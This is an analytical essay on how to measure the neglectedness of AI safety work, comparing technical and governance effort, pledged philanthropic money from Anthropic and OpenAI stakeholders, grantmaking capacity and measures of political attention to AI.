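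| | Flow | Stock |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Studies that people carry out this year | Findings that are still useful |
| Laws | Drafting, lobbying and enforcement this year | Laws in force |
| Skills | Training this year | People who can do the work |
| Relationships | Meetings with officials this year | Officials who still trust the people they met |

Nobody can add findings to laws, so comparisons usually fall back on person-years or dollars.

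### Which one the formula needs

R counts the resources that do work a newcomer would otherwise do, so it includes resources used last year unless someone has to redo that work. Cotton-Barratt derived logarithmic returns for one-off problems, such as answering a scientific question or winning a political reform. Once somebody has answered a question, answering it again is trivial, so for these problems R is a stock that includes the resources used in all past attempts.

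Cotton-Barratt contrasts these problems with known tasks that people repeat many times, such as giving every child a laptop. Testing AI models for dangerous abilities is partly a task of this kind, because developers keep releasing new models. The hours spent testing 2023's models do little to help someone test next month's. For that person, the relevant measure is how many testers are working now, so R is a flow.

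Even for one-off problems, Cotton-Barratt uses both measures. For a sole funder, neglectedness is one divided by everything spent so far. When other people will keep funding the problem, it is one divided by this year's spending, because their money gradually reduces the head start an extra dollar gives.

Suppose a field has spent $1.1 billion in total, including $100 million this year, and its spending grows by 10% a year. An extra $1 million raises the total by 0.091%. Next year the total is 10% larger, so the same million raises it by only 0.083%, and the percentage keeps shrinking after that. Added up over this year and all later years, these percentages come to 1%, which is the extra $1 million divided by this year's $100 million. If the field had grown faster to reach the same spending this year, its past total would be smaller and the first percentage larger, but the percentages would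 also shrink faster. The two effects cancel, so only this year's spending affects the sum.

This calculation suits a problem like nuclear fusion, where an earlier solution means more years of benefit. Work on catastrophic AI risk has something closer to a deadline, because a safety method is of little use if it arrives after the system it should have made safe. For problems with a deadline, Cotton-Barratt (2015) used two other totals for R in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. If today's work doesn't affect how much others do later, R is all past and future work up to the deadline. If today's work attracts later work in proportion, so that a 1% increase in the total so far leads to a 1% increase in the total by the deadline, R is only the work done so far.

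| Kind of work | What R measures |
|---|---|
| A task that people must repeat | This year's effort |
| A one-off problem with continuing benefits and other funders | This year's effort |
| A one-off problem with a deadline, where today's work doesn't affect later work | All effort up to the deadline |
| A one-off problem with a deadline, where today's work attracts more | All effort so far |

Counting future work as well as past work can reverse a ranking. Cotton-Barratt compared safety work for the case where human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work for the case where it takes 20 to 70 years. Using the median guesses of his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, he found that an extra unit of effort was about three times as valuable in the early case when he counted past and future work, but about one and a half times as valuable in the late case when he counted only past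 work. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

Data on past progress may not show whether effort per year or effort so far is the right measure. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, investment in medical research grows by 3% a year while healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, so each 3% increase in resources brings 0.6 months. But if yearly investment has always grown by 3% a year, total investment to date has grown at the same rate, and the figures fit either measure.

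### Adding up the past

If a field has N people now and has grown at a steady rate g, it had N/(1+g) people last year, N/(1+g)² the year before, and so on. These add up to:

cumulative effort = N(1+g)/g

The 2025 headcount gave roughly 600 technical people with fitted growth of 21% a year, and 500 non-technical people with growth of about 30%:

- Technical: 600 × 1.21 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 3,460 person-years
- Governance: 500 × 1.30 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 2,170 person-years

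The technical field is 1.2 times as large as governance by effort per year and 1.6 times as large by effort so far. Its past effort equals 5.8 years of work at its present size, compared with 4.3 years for governance, because governance has grown faster and so was smaller relative to its present size for more of its history.

The growth rates are the weak part of this calculation, especially the 30%. The rounded totals for 2022 and 2025 give different rates. Technical work grew from 300 people to 600, or 26% a year, and governance from 100 to 500, or 71% a year. At 71%, all governance work so far equals only 2.4 years of work at the field's present size. But the 2022 count missed governance organisations that already existed, so the true growth rate was lower.

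Founding dates make it possible to estimate effort so far without a growth rate. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives the year each organisation started and, for three technical ones, the year it closed. Multiplying each organisation's staff by its years of operation gives about 3,490 technical and 2,860 non-technical person-years. Both figures are too high because the calculation holds staff constant. If each organisation instead grew steadily from one person, the totals would be about 45% lower.

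| Method | Technical person-years | Governance person-years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted growth of 21% and 30% | 3,460 | 2,170 | 1.6 |
| Growth between the 2022 and 2025 totals | 2,910 | 1,200 | 2.4 |
| Founding dates, constant staff | 3,490 | 2,860 | 1.2 |
| Founding dates, steady growth from one person | 1,920 | 1,560 | 1.2 |

The founding dates are probably the best guide to the ratio, since they don't depend on a growth rate and the ratio barely changes with the assumption about early staffing. They suggest that past effort was split about as unevenly as present effort. They still leave out some past work, because the governance list has no closed organisations and the technical list includes only a few individual researchers.

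For a problem with a deadline, later work may count too. If the fitted growth rates held for another five years, the totals would reach about 9,000 and 8,000 person-years, and the ratio would fall to 1.1.

### Work that loses its value

A person-year from 2016 may no longer do anything that a newcomer would otherwise have to do. A stock that loses a share d of its value each year follows this rule:

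S(t+1) = (1−d)S(t) + flow

With steady growth, the stock is N(1+g)/(g+d). This equals the cumulative total when d is 0 and N when d is 1, because then nothing survives into the next year. Anyone who measures one-off work by headcount is therefore assuming that everything people did before this year is now useless.

Estimates of d are mostly guesses. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled how fast a funder should spend on two decaying stocks, research and influence, where influence means control, through personal connections or policy, over how AI develops. They guessed that research has a half-life of about 23 years (range 3.5 to 69 years) and influence a half-life of 2.8 years (range three months to almost five years). Cook says he spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The central guesses imply losing 3%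 of research and 22% of influence each year.

To estimate how quickly research loses value, they asked how much of the work on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050. Their answer was between 1% and 30%, which implies a loss of about 4–15% a year, more than their central guess for research as a whole. But the loss may depend on AI progress rather than on the passage of time. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), safety knowledge can lose value as AI becomes more capable, but keeps its value while capabilities stand still. The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work, which lasts 18 months at full speed. In one test case, half of all safety knowledge becomes useless over that period, which at full speed is a loss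 of 37% a year.

The next table applies these rates to a technical field of 600 people growing at 21% and a governance field of 500 people growing at 30%. It treats influence as a stand-in for governance work.

| Yearly loss, research | Yearly loss, governance | Technical stock | Governance stock | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3,460 | 2,170 | 1.6 |
| 3% | 22% | 3,030 | 1,250 | 2.4 |
| 37% | 22% | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1.0 |
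| 37% | 0% | 1,250 | 2,170 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 100% | 600 | 500 | 1.2 |

Depreciation can therefore reverse the order, although none of the growth assumptions did. For alignment to have the smaller stock, alignment research would have to lose at least an eighth of its value each year, even if governance work lost nothing. That rate is within the range implied by Cook and Corlouer's answer about language models, and much slower than the rate in Gan's test case.

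### Which field's work lasts longer

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord, a philosopher then at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave a reason to expect research to keep less of its value. People who work on a distant danger are nearsighted, so they may study the wrong risk or the wrong solution, or do something that later tools would have made easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. This problem affects political influence, money and supporters less, because people can redirect them once the danger is clearer. When Ord wrote, surveyed experts put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, which left plenty of time for early research to turn out to be misdirected.

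This seems to contradict Cook and Corlouer, who expected influence to fade much faster than research. But Ord mainly worried that early researchers would choose the wrong question, while Cook and Corlouer worried that influence fades even when people choose well. A minister who trusts an adviser can help with any AI bill, but only while in office. Influence over a company also matters less if a competitor overtakes that company.

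The results of governance work can disappear quickly. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, held over 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, then closed when its money ran out. Most of the trust from those meetings was presumably lost, since another group's staff would have to build their own relationships. Staff turnover at advocacy groups and in government has the same effect on a smaller scale.

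But some of the group's work could outlast it. Congressional offices had accepted its changes to three draft bills, and before it closed, an employee collected its internal documents for a possible successor. Statutes also last longer than executive orders, because a legislature has to vote again to repeal them. Colorado's legislature postponed the start of its AI law in 2025, but later campaigners can still skip much of the work of writing and passing one.

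Research groups close as well. The Future of Humanity Institute shut in 2024, but its publications are still used. For example, Gan's model relies on a distinction that Nick Bostrom made in 2014, while he was the institute's director, between the danger of having a powerful AI in the world and the danger of building the next one. That distinction is much less likely to become obsolete than a technique for detecting deception in one particular AI model, which could be obsolete as soon as a developer trains the next model differently.

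A single rate of decay for each field is too crude. Laws and general ideas probably last for many years, while relationships and results about particular models fade much sooner. Advocacy depends heavily on relationships, so current headcount is a better guide to the stock of useful past work in advocacy than in theoretical alignment research.

A rapidly decaying stock is also a smaller opportunity than it looks, because new work decays too. At the rates Cook and Corlouer guessed, a person-year of governance work keeps 37% of its value after four years, and a person-year of research keeps 89%. For someone who cares about the situation four years from now, this difference almost cancels the 2.4-fold advantage that governance gets from its smaller stock. The durability of new work belongs under tractability, so people who quote only neglectedness will miss it.

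### An abandoned field and a new one

Suppose 400 people worked on a problem for ten years and then all left. Effort per year is now zero, so by that measure the problem is infinitely neglected. If it was a research problem, the next person inherits 4,000 person-years of papers and failed attempts, and the easy discoveries have already been made. If that work lost 3% of its value each year, about 2,950 person-years would remain after ten idle years. If the 400 were campaigners whose influence faded by 22% a year, only about 330 person-years would remain after the same period, and a newcomer would start almost from scratch. If they inspected new AI models, the old inspections would be nearly irrelevant, and zero would be the right count.

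Suppose a new field hires 500 people on the same day, before anyone has produced a result. Its stock of past work is zero, but all 500 are about to look for the same easy discoveries. An older field has done 2,500 person-years of work and has 100 people left. The older field is far more crowded by past effort, but the new one is five times as crowded by headcount. If both problems need a solution in five years and staffing stays constant, the new field will have done 2,500 person-years of work by then and the older one 3,000, so the two are about equally neglected.

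Two fields with the same total effort may still have made different amounts of progress. Ord compares some research to building a skyscraper, where each storey has to wait for the one below. Five hundred people who start together cannot do ten years of consecutive steps in one year, so the new field may be further behind despite having the same number of person-years. One more person may also help it less, if most of the staff are waiting for the first steps to be finished.

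## Money pledged but not yet spent

Money that donors have promised but not yet granted is a stock, like past research, but it has not yet paid for any work. Most of this committed capital had no market price until 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading. At the offer price of $83 a share, the pledges to good causes by the company, its employees and its seven co-founders were worth about $248 billion. Manifund expects the funders it tracks to give $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026. Including or excluding the promised money therefore changes R more than any mistake in adding up grants would.

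### Who has promised what

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values at $112 billion. The pledge is not legally binding. Anthropic's IPO filing describes it as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), and the co-founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients.

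The value of the Anthropic co-founders' 80% giving pledge depends on the company's share price. Early in 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledge at $37.8 billion. In October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the latest private share price to put it at $79.4 billion. The pledge more than doubled in value in less than a year, although the co-founders had promised the same 80% throughout.

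Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, into a new Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a set baseline. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) rules out using these shares for lobbying or political giving in any country.

The fund is a limited liability company, so it is exempt from the rule that American foundations must pay out at least 5% of their endowment (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). Anthropic has announced no timetable for spending. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement was closer to an intention than an act.

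About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a scheme that matches the shares they give to charity. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that, at $95 a share, employees have pledged $23 billion and matching will add $53 billion. At the offer price, the pledges and matching together come to about $66 billion.

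Little of this money is available yet, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Restrictions on the co-founders' shares last up to a year, although they may be able to sell some after about six months.

The OpenAI Foundation's holding is larger than any of Anthropic's three commitments. At the end of 2025, the foundation had $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It granted about $41 million that year, or 0.025% of the total. It has since approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Its longer-term plans are vaguer. An AI-written article on a Chinese news site, 产经前哨's *OpenAI基金会的资金，会有多少投向AI风险防控？* (2026), mentions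 an initial commitment of $25 billion, but that sum covers health as well as AI resilience.

Projections for AI philanthropy as a whole are larger. According to Pollard, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects roughly $40 billion a year if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. OpenAI plans to do so in 2027.

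Both projections cover every cause, from global health to animal welfare. Reaching the projected amounts would require fast giving, higher share prices or other donors. A 5% annual payout from Anthropic's $248 billion and the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion would come to only about $21 billion a year.

### Does a pledge make a field less neglected today?

Some people would count all the pledged money, because they think a donor who gives to AI safety today is paying for work that Anthropic's co-founders would otherwise pay for soon. Adding the co-founders' $112 billion to the $1.85 billion expected for 2026 makes R about 61 times larger, so 1/R falls by more than 98%. But this adds a stock to a yearly flow, and it assumes that the co-founders will keep their pledges and spend everything on AI risk.

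Counting only grants already made avoids these mistakes, and outsiders can check many of the grants. It is the right count for someone asking how crowded the field is this month, because shares that their owner cannot sell until next spring are not yet paying any researcher's salary, so they do not reduce the work left for a newcomer.

But it misses that other funders already act on pledges. In July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work in future. Berger said that month that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot, in part because it wanted to spend faster in response to AI wealth. When one funder's pledge leads another to spend its reserves sooner, the field starts to become more crowded before any of the pledged money is granted.

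The remaining option is to count what the pledge will probably pay out each year. For most decisions this is the best of the three, since a project that starts next year will compete with next year's grants. If the work has a deadline, R should include the expected payouts up to that date. For example, a pledge that will pay out $0.56 billion a year from the middle of 2027 adds about $0.8 billion to R if the deadline is the end of 2028, and about $2.5 billion if it is the end of 2031. People who expect dangerous AI soon should therefore give pledges less weight than people who expect it later.

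### Discounting a pledge

The expected yearly amount is a product of four terms:

expected money per year = pledge × chance it is honoured × share for catastrophic AI risk × yearly payout

If 10% of the co-founders' $112 billion goes to catastrophic AI risk, that is $11.2 billion. If they pay out 5% of that a year, the field gets $0.56 billion a year, almost exactly what Manifund's funders gave in 2025. If there is a 50% chance that they honour the pledge, the expected amount falls to $0.28 billion a year. They might also honour only part of it, in which case the second term should be the fraction they are expected to give.

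The first term comes from a market price, and the other three are assumptions. The next table shows the result of changing each assumption on its own, then of using all the low values together and all the high values together.

| Assumption changed | New value | Expected money per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $560 million |
| Value of the pledge | $79.4 billion instead of $112 billion | $397 million |
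| Chance it is honoured | 50% instead of 100% | $280 million |
| Share for catastrophic AI risk | 2% instead of 10% | $112 million |
| Share for catastrophic AI risk | 50% instead of 10% | $2.8 billion |
| Yearly payout | 1% instead of 5% | $112 million |
| Yearly payout | 20% instead of 5% | $2.2 billion |
| All three low | 50%, 2% and 1% | $11 million |
| All three high | 100%, 50% and 20% | $11.2 billion |

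The highest result is a thousand times the lowest. Any single figure for the pledge's effect on neglectedness depends mostly on a guess about the co-founders' intentions.

The historical evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic's co-founders will follow through. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives have given away their whole fortune. David Callahan, founder of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first because they are busy, but he expects the co-founders to keep their promise eventually. The co-founders also have one less reason than most founders to hold on to their shares. According to Sataua, each can give away 98% of their stake and still help direct the special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

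The share for catastrophic AI risk is harder to guess. In a January essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the pledge and warned about AI's risks, but he argued that people who get rich from AI should address its economic consequences. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, has talked about research on diseases and sharing prosperity around the world. But several co-founders have long-standing ties to effective altruism, whose donors give unusually large sums to AI safety. Those donors also give to malaria charities, so even a co-founder who followed the movement's advice closely might give only a small share to AI risk.

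A foundation must by law pay out at least 5% a year, but the co-founders don't have to use a foundation. If they choose donor-advised funds, no rule requires any payout. The OpenAI Foundation's recent approvals come to about $1.5 billion a year, or 0.9% of its holding. Faster giving is also plausible. Soskis expects a sense of peril to make AI donors more urgent than earlier ones, and a payout of 20% a year would mean that the co-founders wanted to finish in five years.

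The share given to AI risk and the payout rate may also be correlated. If AI comes to look more dangerous, the co-founders will probably give a larger share to AI risk and give it faster. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with an 18% share and a 9% payout rate, the other with a 2% share and a 1% rate. The averages are still 10% and 5%, but the expected amount is $0.92 billion a year instead of $0.56 billion, because nearly all the money is given in the first future.

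Other pools of money need their own assumptions. The ones below are illustrative.

| Source | Value | Honoured | Share for AI risk | Yearly payout | Expected per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | 70% | 10% | 5% | $0.39 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | 100% | 2% | 5% | $0.07 billion |
| Employees' gifts and match | $66 billion | 90% | 20% | 10% | $1.19 billion |
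| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | 100% | 10% | 1% | $0.17 billion |

The estimate assumes that a small share of the Public Benefit Fund will go to AI risk, because Anthropic's only detailed example of a use for the fund is helping workers whom AI displaces. It assumes a larger share for the employees' money, because many of them joined a company that advertises its concern with safety. On these assumptions, the smallest pool contributes the most to AI risk, and the total is about $1.8 billion a year. That would nearly double the amount Manifund expects for 2026, though the two figures overlap a little because Manifund's already includes the OpenAI Foundation.

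### The shortage of grantmakers

Spending the money requires people to evaluate grants. Julian Hazell, of Coefficient Giving, estimated in early 2026 that between 30 and 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. If each handled the roughly $30 million a year that Muehlhauser expected from a new grantmaker, together they could handle $0.9 to $1.8 billion a year, no more than the field is already expected to receive in 2026. Another $0.56 billion a year would require about 19 more evaluators. If a tenth of Berger's $40 billion went to AI risk, it would require about 130 more.

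The limit is probably less strict than that. By November Manifund had counted 43 people working on grants in Coefficient Giving's AI teams alone, so Hazell's estimate may already be too low. Grants can also get bigger, and checking a $50 million grant to an established organisation does not take ten times as long as checking a $5 million one. Some new donors will also give to groups they know, without asking a professional.

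Still, the experience of Coefficient Giving's technical team suggests evaluators were the main constraint there. The team tripled its staff in about a year, and its grants grew about as fast. Hazell thought the impact of each dollar stayed about the same, whereas it should have fallen if good projects had been running out. This judgement comes from inside the organisation that made the grants, so it deserves some caution, but others have made similar complaints. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, told Pollard that deploying philanthropic money is hard and never automatic.

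A field can therefore have plenty of money but too few people to distribute it. Suppose grantmakers can distribute at most $1.8 billion a year and donors already offer $2 billion. Another $1 billion in pledges adds nothing to this year's R, whereas one more grantmaker adds $30 million. The field would still need people to take up careers in grantmaking, even though it wouldn't need more donations.

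### Giving before the money arrives

If much more money is coming, a dollar may do more good now than later. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a programme for detecting new pathogens, made this case in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) while deciding how much to give that December. He usually gives away half his income and was considering using savings to give more.

In his example, other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000. He can give it all now or split it evenly between the two years. The $100,000 he could give in either year is 9% of this year's funding but 1% of next year's. If returns are logarithmic in each year, it does about nine times as much good now as next year.

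The conclusion depends on treating the two years separately. If the charity has one goal with a deadline, and only total spending by then matters, it will have $11.2 million whichever way Kaufman gives. When a commenter asked how quickly returns fall, Kaufman replied that his argument was mainly about smooth funding. Organisations need time to hire and train people, so they can use a steady rise in funding better than a sudden jump. The case for giving early is therefore strong for a group that wants to grow before the money arrives, but weaker for a study that could start just as well next year.

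Large funders can also close the gap. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving and GiveWell should already be moving money from years when it will do less good to years when it will do more. Coefficient Giving's decision to spend faster is a step in that direction, and each such step reduces a small donor's advantage from giving early.

Anthropic's listing date was hard to predict. The forecast in Kaufman's post had a median of June 2027, and one commenter gave even odds that the company would never list. Anthropic listed about seven months before that median. But because of the limits on selling shares, someone who gives in December 2026 is still giving before most of the money arrives.

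### The FTX precedent

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund made large grants for AI safety and related causes with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. An EA Forum commenter recalled that available funding for AI safety roughly doubled, and many people left well-paid jobs to start organisations. Within months the exchange collapsed and funding returned to its old level, but more people were now competing for it. The commenter guessed that perhaps hundreds of people had made costly decisions they would not have made without the FTX money. Some groups had to return grants they had already received.

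Suppose a field has 500 people and $100 million a year, or $200,000 per person. A new donor promises another $100 million a year, so 250 more people join. If the donor then fails before paying anything, the field is more crowded than it was before the pledge, with 750 people sharing the original $100 million, or about $133,000 each.

Anthropic differs from FTX, whose founder, Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud. Anthropic sells a real product and had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Kaufman told Transformer that even if the AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back gifts of shares that employees had earned legitimately. But one commenter on his post thought that effective altruists had drawn too narrow a lesson from FTX, because young, fast-growing and unprofitable companies often fail without any fraud.

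A fall in Anthropic's share price would by itself reduce the value of these pledges. TechCrunch estimated the company's charitable commitments, excluding the co-founders' pledge, at $156 billion on the first day of trading. Two trading days later, the same shares were worth about $144 billion. The difference is more than six times what Manifund expects all its funders to give in 2026.

Having several donors protects an organisation less than usual, because so many of them hold AI shares. A crash in the sector would shrink the co-founders' pledge, the employees' gifts and the OpenAI Foundation's holding together. Stan observes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. For someone deciding whether to leave a job, money already in an organisation's bank account should therefore count for much more than the same expected amount from pledges.

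### Signs that the money will favour technical work

The restrictions and stated priorities attached to this money favour technical work. Anthropic's fund cannot use its shares for lobbying, which rules out an important part of governance work but does not limit alignment work. The OpenAI Foundation describes its AI resilience programme as support for "practical technical solutions". A commenter on Kaufman's post said that much of the Anthropic equity that employees have pledged must go to ordinary charities rather than lobbying groups.

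The donors' opinions and interests suggest the same. Transformer expected the money to go to groups that evaluate models, do alignment research or write pragmatic governance frameworks, and said that PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, would probably get little. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has argued for helping companies do more to reduce risk without slowing them down. He also wrote that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kind of nonprofit that might review the company's safety claims. An employee whose wealth is in Anthropic shares has a financial reason to prefer such work to a campaign to stop the company from training its next model.

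However, Anthropic has given $40 million this year to the campaign group Public First Action, which it says is meant to raise the salience of AI policy. The money did not come from the fund. Public First Action cannot use it to influence elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. By early 2026, Anthropic employees had also given $401,250 to campaigns supporting four candidates who favour AI safety rules. One AI safety researcher reported giving $129,000 to political causes of this kind in 2025, more than their income that year. These sums are tiny next to the $23 billion of pledged shares, but they were given before most employees could sell their shares.

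Technical work may also get less than the rules suggest. Anthropic says it keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because that research has commercial value, and that it created the fund for other kinds of giving. Some technical groups will refuse the money. The testing organisation METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives because it needs to judge them impartially.

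Despite the ban on lobbying, the fund could still support governance work, such as a think tank that studies treaties or a fellowship that trains civil servants. Other funders may also adjust. If Anthropic's employees pay for most alignment research, Coefficient Giving can move its own grants towards policy, and the final split between technical and policy work could be more even than the new donors' preferences. Employees' own donations will therefore probably favour technical work, but this is much less certain for the co-founders' donations and nearly impossible to predict for the fund, which has not yet named a recipient.

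## Political attention as a resource

Advocates need legislators and officials to spend time on a problem. Anthropic, for example, says it funds Public First Action to draw more attention to AI policy. Budgets and staff lists don't record how much time policymakers spend on a problem, and how often they discuss AI is an imperfect measure. American politicians now discuss AI far more than they did before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but this doesn't mean that governance has all the attention it needs. A legislator who talks about AI may be talking about deepfakes or data centres, and may want fewer rules.

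### Attention, salience, support and action

Political attention is the limited time and agenda space that decision-makers give to an issue. Salience is how prominent the issue is to voters or in the media. Support means agreement with a particular response, and action is what a government then does, such as passing a law or hiring inspectors.

An issue can have some of these without the others. In September 2026 Senator Chris Van Hollen called for "mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). He was giving AI attention and supporting a response, but his statement did not make law. A policy can also have wide support and little salience. The September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies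 to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Yet hardly any Americans name AI as the country's main problem. A committee can also give AI attention without supporting a response, for example by spending a whole day hearing arguments that a safety law would help China.

### Why attention is scarce and comes in bursts

Members of Congress rely on a few staffers to decide what deserves their time. MIT Comm Lab's *Congressional hill meeting*, a guide for scientists, explains that one staffer may cover education, science, technology and agriculture. Meetings usually last 15–30 minutes. Staffers rarely have time to work out policies themselves, so they mostly choose which visitors' requests to pass on.

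*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, argues that a legislature as a whole can deal with only a few issues at once and leaves the rest to small groups of specialists. Policy on most issues therefore barely changes for years, then changes a great deal when the issue reaches the main agenda.

Gallup's *Most Important Problem* poll, which regularly asks Americans to name the country's biggest problem, shows how one issue draws public attention away from another. In early September 2001, 39% named an economic problem. A month later, after the attacks of 11 September, only 20% did, although the economy was in recession in both months. The figure reached 86% in February 2009, during the financial crisis. It had fallen to 9% by July 2020, when about one in ten American workers was unemployed but the pandemic dominated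 the news. So a problem can be large and unsolved even when few people name it.

The economist Anthony Downs described a typical cycle of public attention in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). Experts worry about a problem before the public does. Some event then alarms the public, which at first expects a quick solution. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, lose interest and turn to something newer. Downs added that agencies and programmes created while interest is high often survive its decline. This gives advocates a reason to push for laws and permanent staff while the public is still interested.

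A burst of attention doesn't always lead to a law. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that three things have to coincide: a problem that politicians recognise, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood. He called such a moment a policy window. Windows often close quickly, so advocates who start drafting after one opens may finish too late.

### What each measure captures

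A congressional hearing takes several legislators' time at once, which makes hearings a fairly direct measure of attention. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 18 witnesses at hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The drop of about a fifth from 2023 to 2025 is too small to show that interest is fading, though the pattern could be the start of Downs's cycle. Witness counts don't show what the witnesses wanted. In the Congress that began in 2025, 37% of them came from industry, compared with 13% in the Congress of 2017–18.

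American states passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025, up from fewer than ten in 2020. These figures measure action rather than attention, and they count every law equally. The AI law Texas passed in 2025 counts as one law, even though legislators had removed most of the duties that the original proposal placed on private companies. Bills that never pass are a better sign of attention, but still a weak one, because a legislator can introduce a bill and never work on it again.

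Federal regulations are even harder to interpret. Stanford HAI counts 58 related to AI in 2025. They include an executive order that told agencies to drop measures taken under President Biden's AI order if they conflicted with the new policy, and another that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Using the total to measure progress on safety would count both orders as progress.

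Debate transcripts allow a finer measure because anyone can search them for particular words. But searches for "artificial intelligence" or "extinction" will also find speeches unrelated to AI risk, such as those about farm drones or salmon. Someone has to read the passages to count how often legislators discuss losing control of AI, and record whether each speaker took the danger seriously or mocked it.

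News coverage measures media attention to an issue. It also influences the other measures, since staffers read the news and committees hold hearings on what it covers. A rise in coverage followed by a rise in hearings may therefore be a single burst of interest counted twice.

Staff time would be the most useful measure of political attention for an advocate, but nobody records it. Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy until it closed, estimated that the average congressional staffer may have only 20–30 minutes a year to think about AI, which a single meeting would use up. That estimate is hard to reconcile with his group's record of about 200 meetings a year. If each of the 535 members of Congress had one staffer with 25 minutes for AI, those staffers would have about 220 hours a year in total, and 200 meetings of 22 minutes each would take up a third of that. Either the staffers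 who handle technology have much more time for AI than the average, or the meetings persuaded them to make more.

Another advocate, who had 50–70 meetings with congressional staffers, found them busy but surprisingly open-minded. The advocate warns in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* that such meetings are hard to judge, because staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors.

Staffers also ration their time according to what they think voters want. In spring 2026 Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staffers which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. Only 6% chose AI or data centres, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living.

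Opinion polls can make AI look like a leading public concern or a negligible one. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters that asked about both belief and priorities. Here are its results next to those of the Quinnipiac and Gallup polls:

| What the poll measured | Result | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
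| Belief that AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% | Jain, May–June 2026 |
| AI as one of a voter's two top issues | 6% | Jain, May–June 2026 |
| Computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 1% | Gallup, September 2026 |

Respondents can say they are "somewhat concerned" without weighing AI against other issues, and 35 of the 73 percentage points in the first row come from people who gave that answer. A question about top issues requires people to choose between AI and their other concerns. Gallup's question is stricter still, because people have to name AI unprompted.

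Politicians seeking re-election have more reason to respond to the lower figures. In November 2026, about four in ten midterm voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026). That left about three in ten for all other issues.

### How attention to AI divides

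Hearings, laws and polls about AI cover many subjects besides catastrophic risk. Stanford HAI sorts the witnesses at AI hearings by subject. The figures for the House of Representatives from 2017 to 2025 are:

| Subject | House witnesses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General AI governance | 60 | 21% |
| National security and defence | 49 | 17% |
| Finance and economic policy | 36 | 13% |
| Research and innovation | 30 | 11% |
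| Government modernisation | 29 | 10% |
| User risks, rights and protections | 20 | 7% |
| Privacy and legal matters | 18 | 6% |
| Education and workforce | 15 | 5% |
| Health, industry, transport and energy | 26 | 9% |

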